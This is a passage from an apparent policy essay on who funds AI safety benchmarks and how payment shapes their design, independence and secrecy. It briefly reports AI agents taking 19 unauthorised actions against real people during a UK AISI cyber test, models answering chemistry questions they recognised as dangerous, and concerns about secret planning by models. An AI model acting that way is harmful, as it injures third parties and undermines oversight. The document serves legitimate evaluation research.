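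The type of grant also matters. In the public-goods example, a fixed sum with no conditions would not change investment, because the producer would still gain too little from a second unit of work. A grant that covered 75% of the cost of every unit would raise investment from 1 to 16, the best level for society. A grant programme could therefore fail even if incentives are important, because the money might not have changed the cost of doing more.

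Neither Li and colleagues' survey nor Esposito and Zhang's model tests these predictions. The survey describes finished benchmarks but not the designs that authors rejected, and the model uses no data on how authors choose designs.

A funder with more good applicants than money could run a fairly clean test by choosing among them by lottery and comparing the benchmarks that funded and unfunded teams built over the next two years. To detect a rise in containerised designs from 10% to 30%, it would need about 60 teams in each group, or three times as many teams as there are benchmarks in the survey. Interviews would be cheaper. Researchers could ask authors which designs they had considered, what each would have cost and why they dropped it, then check the answers against early drafts and grant applications written before the authors knew how the project would turn out.

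## Who could pay for more demanding benchmarks

Governments, AI companies and foundations all fund AI testing, and any of them could pay for more realistic environments. So far, much of their money has gone to other things, such as software for running tests, hidden questions and studies of particular models. Each also has its own reasons to withhold a test, soften it or stop funding it.

### Governments

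In October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million to its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also pays for staff, computing and confidential tests, so only part of that sum could go to public benchmarks.

UK AISI has probably helped other benchmark authors most by releasing free software. It released Inspect, its platform for running tests, in 2024 (*Fourth progress report*). It added a toolkit for running agents in secure isolation in August 2025, and released more of the software behind its own evaluations in June 2026. This spending helps demanding designs more than convenient ones, because an author who wants to give an agent a real shell needs isolation tools, while one who simulates an inbox inside a Python program gains little from them.

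The institute has also paid outsiders to write tests. In late 2024, UK AISI ran a bounty for evaluations of autonomous agents and offered to license scaffolds. Applicants submitted an idea first, so they did not have to build a whole test in the hope of selling it. The institute extended the deadline because more people were interested than it had expected. People therefore seem willing to write such tests, though their interest is not evidence of the quality of their work.

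Public funding doesn't make live testing safe. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, it counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but anyone who funds such tests would also have to pay for that kind of monitoring.

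The main public body in the United States is CAISSI, formerly called CAISI. Its newest benchmark is DualChem, which Scale AI built under a joint research agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, chemistry that could be used for good or harm. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but not money, so Scale presumably paid its own costs.

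Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The finding is useful, but the benchmark has no environment for an agent to act in. If each answer cost one cent, running all the models on every question would cost about $180.

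NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has mostly paid for this kind of secrecy. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme starts with models that handle images as well as text. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI combined nine widely used public benchmarks when it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals. CAISI's containerised extension of AgentDojo is an exception.

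Governments can obtain access that most researchers lack. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let CAISI test models before release. But outsiders may never see the results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

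President Trump had signed an order that month for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A letter in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order and argues that published findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

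Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a cyber benchmark with working exploits could help attackers. But even an excellent classified benchmark does little to change what other authors build, because they can't reuse its environment, nobody outside can find its faults, and the people who made it get no publication.

In 2025 the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety. Five of the six lots covered particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing agents on many benchmarks. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model in order to evaluate it, so European testers need not rely entirely on companies' goodwill. The drawback of relying on a regulator is that it buys the tests it needs for enforcement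 and may want to keep them secret from the companies it regulates.

### AI companies

AI companies have the computing power, models and records of real use that a realistic benchmark needs, but they may ask outsiders for convenient tests. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside evaluations, though it didn't name a total budget. It asked for tests that reflected realistic threats and drew on expert knowledge, but it also wanted them to be automated where possible, need little setup and ideally include thousands of tasks. A company that tests every new model has good reason to want those conveniences, but a researcher who followed the advice would probably have chosen a simulated environment over a realistic one.

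Company money can pay for a demanding benchmark but also make its results harder to trust, as with Epoch AI's FrontierMath. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems, which gave Epoch AI enough money to hire specialist mathematicians. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the funding, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers had to trust that it had not.

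Companies also decide who may test their models and for how long. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, often through a single shared connection that limits how much they can run.

A grant can't remove that limit. Suppose a tester wants to run 200 tasks five times each on one model, each run takes an hour, and the company allows five runs at once. The test takes 200 hours, or a little over eight days. A tester with only five days would have to drop tasks or repeats, however much money they had. Convenient tests fit such a schedule better because their runs are shorter.

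Some AI companies have begun to work more with outside assessors. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but says the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic has also expanded its work with outsiders.

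Even with full access, an evaluator would be studying only one company's models and practices. The work helps the rest of the field only if the evaluator can publish the tasks or methods, or use them at a second company. The first company has little reason to pay for either, because its rivals would get the benefit.

### Foundations

Foundations have come closest to paying for demanding designs directly. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) invited proposals for benchmarks that test agents on realistic and consequential tasks. One grant gave a team at Carnegie Mellon University about $550,000 over two years to test agents on the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants, and the team produced *TheAgentCompany*.

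OpenAgentSafety, one of the few containerised safety benchmarks in the survey by Li and colleagues, later reused that environment's local copies of workplace websites. A foundation's grant for measuring ability had therefore paid for much of a demanding safety environment. This is a single case, and the two teams had ties to the same university, so other groups might have found the environment harder to reuse.

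In early 2025, Open Philanthropy made a second call for proposals, offering $200,000 to $5 million per project for tests of dangerous abilities, research on evaluation methods and better access for outside evaluators. In the same period, Schmidt Sciences announced a $10 million programme for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, an average of about $370,000 each. That average would cover the estimated $150,000 of labour in *TheAgentCompany* and leave money for running tests, but it would not cover a $1 million environment.

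In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Because it mixes company and charitable money, it has some of the strengths and conflicts of interest of both kinds of funding.

Foundations depend less on AI sales than companies do, but their donors may still have money in AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research groups, are tied to the industry through donors and former employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the forum's rules allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

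A donor with shares in an AI company could lose money if a test went badly. That gives the donor a motive to interfere, but it is not evidence that the donor did, and Bak-Coleman's main example is an invented family. Still, publishing donors' holdings would cost very little and let readers judge.

The more ordinary weakness is that many grants last one or two years, while an environment needs repairs for as long as people use it. If upkeep costs 15% of the building price each year, a $1 million environment needs another $600,000 over the four years after completion. A foundation with $1.6 million could pay for one environment and its upkeep, or it could announce a second, which would look better in an annual report but leave both short of money.

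### What each form of payment changes

The form of payment affects which costs an author can avoid:

| Instrument | Cost or reward it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for skilled labour before there is a paper | Often ends before upkeep does |
| Prize or bounty | Rewards finished work, even without a paper | Losers bear their own costs |
| Purchase contract | Pays for whatever the buyer specifies, including upkeep | The buyer may keep the results |
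| Donated computing and model access | Lowers the cost of running and repeating tests | Leaves the cost of building unchanged |
| Shared environment | Lowers building, isolation and repair costs for every user | Every user inherits the same faults |

Prizes suit small pieces of work. If four equally good teams compete for a $100,000 prize, each can expect to win $25,000 on average, so a team that cares only about the money shouldn't spend more than that. Few teams would build a realistic simulated company on those terms. A bounty for writing one task or scoring check, or for finding one serious fault in an existing benchmark, involves much less risk.

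Donated computing credits can pay for running a benchmark, but not for the labour needed to build a realistic environment. About $22,000 in credits would cover the earlier comparison of 12 models on 200 tasks with five repeats. If the credits come from an AI company, the company would have to agree not to store the test questions or train on them, because the questions pass through its systems whenever a researcher uses the credits.

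A contract gives the payer the most control over design. It could require real mail software in an isolated container, measurement of useful work and three years of repairs, with the last payment due only after the third year. A grant could include the same conditions, but researchers usually expect more freedom from a grant, and they may have good reason to change the plan if they find an unexpected fault. An overly detailed contract would prevent such changes.

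### One environment for twenty groups

If a funder pays $1 million for a realistic simulated company and 20 research groups use it, the cost is $50,000 per group. Building a separate environment of the same quality for each group would cost $20 million. Four years of upkeep, as in the earlier example, would raise the cost of the shared environment to $80,000 per group.

The time saved may matter more to authors than the money. In the earlier publication example, a demanding benchmark became as rewarding as a convenient one when its building time fell from 12 months to 4. A group that starts with working mail servers, accounts and reset software could plausibly save those eight months, because it would only have to write the tasks and checks.

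But all 20 groups would depend on one design. If the simulated company had no telephone system, none of the groups could study an agent that makes calls. If the reset software left old files behind, those files could distort all 20 sets of results.

Assume that any environment has a 10% chance of a serious fault that its users don't notice, and that faults in different environments are independent:

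| Arrangement | Building cost | Cost per group | Chance that all 20 groups are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment for all 20 | $1 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| Two, with 10 groups each | $2 million | $100,000 | 1% |
| Four, with 5 groups each | $4 million | $200,000 | 0.01% |
| One for each group | $20 million | $1 million | Practically zero |

An average of two groups are affected in every row, but adding environments makes it less likely that a fault affects every group and leaves none to expose it. A second environment costs another $1 million and cuts the chance of a universal fault by nine percentage points, while the third and fourth together cut it by less than one. With these numbers, two environments from different teams look like a better purchase than one or four.

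The example may understate the benefits of sharing, because 20 groups are more likely to notice a fault than one. It may also overstate the benefits of separate environments, because two teams that use the same software can inherit the same fault. A funder could ask the second team to avoid the first team's code where possible.

An organization also has to run the shared environment, which means issuing numbered versions, publishing the score of an agent that does nothing, and deciding which users' changes to accept. UK AISI already maintains shared testing software, so it could take on the job more easily than a university group on a two-year grant. If a government body ran one environment, a foundation could pay an independent group to run the other.

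### What NIST asks of automated benchmarks

Funders that want to set conditions may look to official guidance. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

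Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (whether a result holds outside the test), control of costs and getting good performance from the model. Evaluators should also document their settings, look for bugs, report statistical uncertainty and limit their claims to what the results support. NIST lists worst-case testing and the release of transcripts, the full records of runs, as emerging practices.

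The NIST draft somewhat favours convenient designs, mainly because it is about automated tests and so includes little about long human review or observation of agents at work. NIST also treats the number of repeats chiefly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. But external validity gives evaluators a reason to choose a realistic environment, and limiting their claims keeps them from presenting a simulated inbox as a real one. An evaluator could follow the draft closely with either a convenient or a more demanding design.

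The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a requirement. They tested 14 models and ran each task five times, because two agents that each succeed on 70% of runs can fail in very different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which its users can then avoid, while the other may fail on any task. The researchers also recommend rewording instructions, introducing technical faults and reporting how severe each failure is. They developed the measures they are promoting, but the argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on those measures.

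A funder could satisfy most of these requests cheaply. In the earlier comparison of 12 models, running each task five times instead of once adds about $17,700, much less than a new environment costs. If funders required repeated runs in every grant and paid for them, convenient benchmarks would improve as well as demanding ones.

No official guidance yet fills the gap on environments. The Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains that an international network of government institutes left agent tests and the building of new evaluations out of its July 2026 guidance. For agent tests, the network referred evaluators to AI 800-2 and other documents. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases what people can do, which is a different kind of test.

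*How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop to conclude that many existing practices suit agents poorly, and it calls for a plan of research on measurement. Funders could start by paying several teams to run the same tasks and attacks in a simulated inbox, a containerised mail server and a set of controlled live accounts, a comparison that nobody has yet made properly. If the failure rates hardly differed, the money for realistic environments would be better spent elsewhere.

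### Buying evidence instead of verdicts

A funder also has to decide what to pay for. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and previously made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, thinks outside groups should concentrate on producing new evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify. There is no settled way to measure that risk, and a good benchmark score may show only that a company has trained its model to do well on the benchmark.

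Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other in public, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

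Her employer would benefit from more funding for outside investigations. She also writes mainly about catastrophic loss of control, where a model's secret planning may matter more than a leaked invoice. But her third reason applies to any safety benchmark. A funder that buys only a score can't tell a careful test from a careless one, but if it also buys the transcripts, scoring rules and failed attempts, another researcher can find the mistakes.

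Even people who favour publication accept some limits on it. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra acknowledges that evaluators have limited time and will have to remove some company secrets. A contract can prevent later arguments by stating who may remove material and for what reasons.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make evaluations useful now that companies have agreed to let outsiders in. An evaluator could spend three months inside a company and learn little without a good test to run, so gaining access shouldn't count as a result. A benchmark funder's reason to pay for or negotiate access is that a test needs it to produce observations that someone else can check.

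Companies and funders may be tempted to count how many evaluators got access because that number is easy to report. But a report that only states "six evaluators had access" leaves out how many runs they made, which tools the agent had and whether anyone could publish an unfavourable result. If part of a grant were paid only when evaluators delivered that information, they would have a reason to insist on it.

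### Separating the payer from the result

Pooling money from several payers can reduce conflicts of interest. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with more than £15 million, combines public money with support from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. It funds alignment research in general, but a benchmark fund could work the same way. If five companies each paid $2 million a year, none would supply more than a fifth of the budget.

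Pooling funds prevents one company from buying a test that favours its model over a rival's. But the companies would still have shared interests, such as avoiding a test that makes all their agents look unsafe. Public or charitable money would help counter those interests if it were a large enough part of the total.

The British government will invest £100 million in the country's new AI Biosecurity Lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the total. The conflict of interest may be mild because the lab's purpose is to protect against biological threats. The same split would be hard to defend in a fund that graded the companies' own agents.

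The next safeguard is to let someone other than the funder choose the benchmark's design. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

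These conditions would rule out an obvious bribe, but an evaluator who receives a fixed fee may still write a gentler report to be invited back. Bak-Coleman points out that the forum's separate operating rules can't deal with a company that withholds future access, and that their employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

A company could reduce that pressure by committing to several rounds in advance. Under a three-round agreement, an evaluator could not lose its place in the next round because of its first two reports, though it still could because of the third. A pool could go further and assign evaluators by lot, so that no company chose its own. The lottery would need enough qualified groups, and strict rules about past employment would reduce their number because many experts have worked for an AI company. Publishing evaluators' past jobs and requiring a waiting period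 before new ones would exclude fewer people than a complete ban.

The remaining conflict is between open evidence and private test items. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures but protecting the items, with independent governance and lasting public investment. In their model, each item has an exposure *z* between 0 and 1, which rises as the item leaks or developers train for its format. The item keeps 1 − *z* of its power to distinguish AI models. An item with an exposure of 0.6 has therefore lost 60% of that power, even if its difficulty is still right.

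Publishing a benchmark's procedure exposes much less than publishing the full benchmark. For an email benchmark, a funder could release the mail server, the tools, the scoring software and a few sample attacks, and keep the other attacks private. Other groups could then inspect the environment and build on it. This approach also suits realistic benchmarks, because the environment is more expensive to build than the attacks and stays useful longer.

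Outsiders would still need a way to check the private tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and its maintainers publish a random 100 each year and write 100 replacements. At 8 hours per task and $50 an hour, the replacements cost $40,000 a year. If 25 of the 500 tasks shared a scoring fault, the first release would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Users would learn of the fault up to a year late, so a second evaluator should have confidential access to all 500 tasks from the start.
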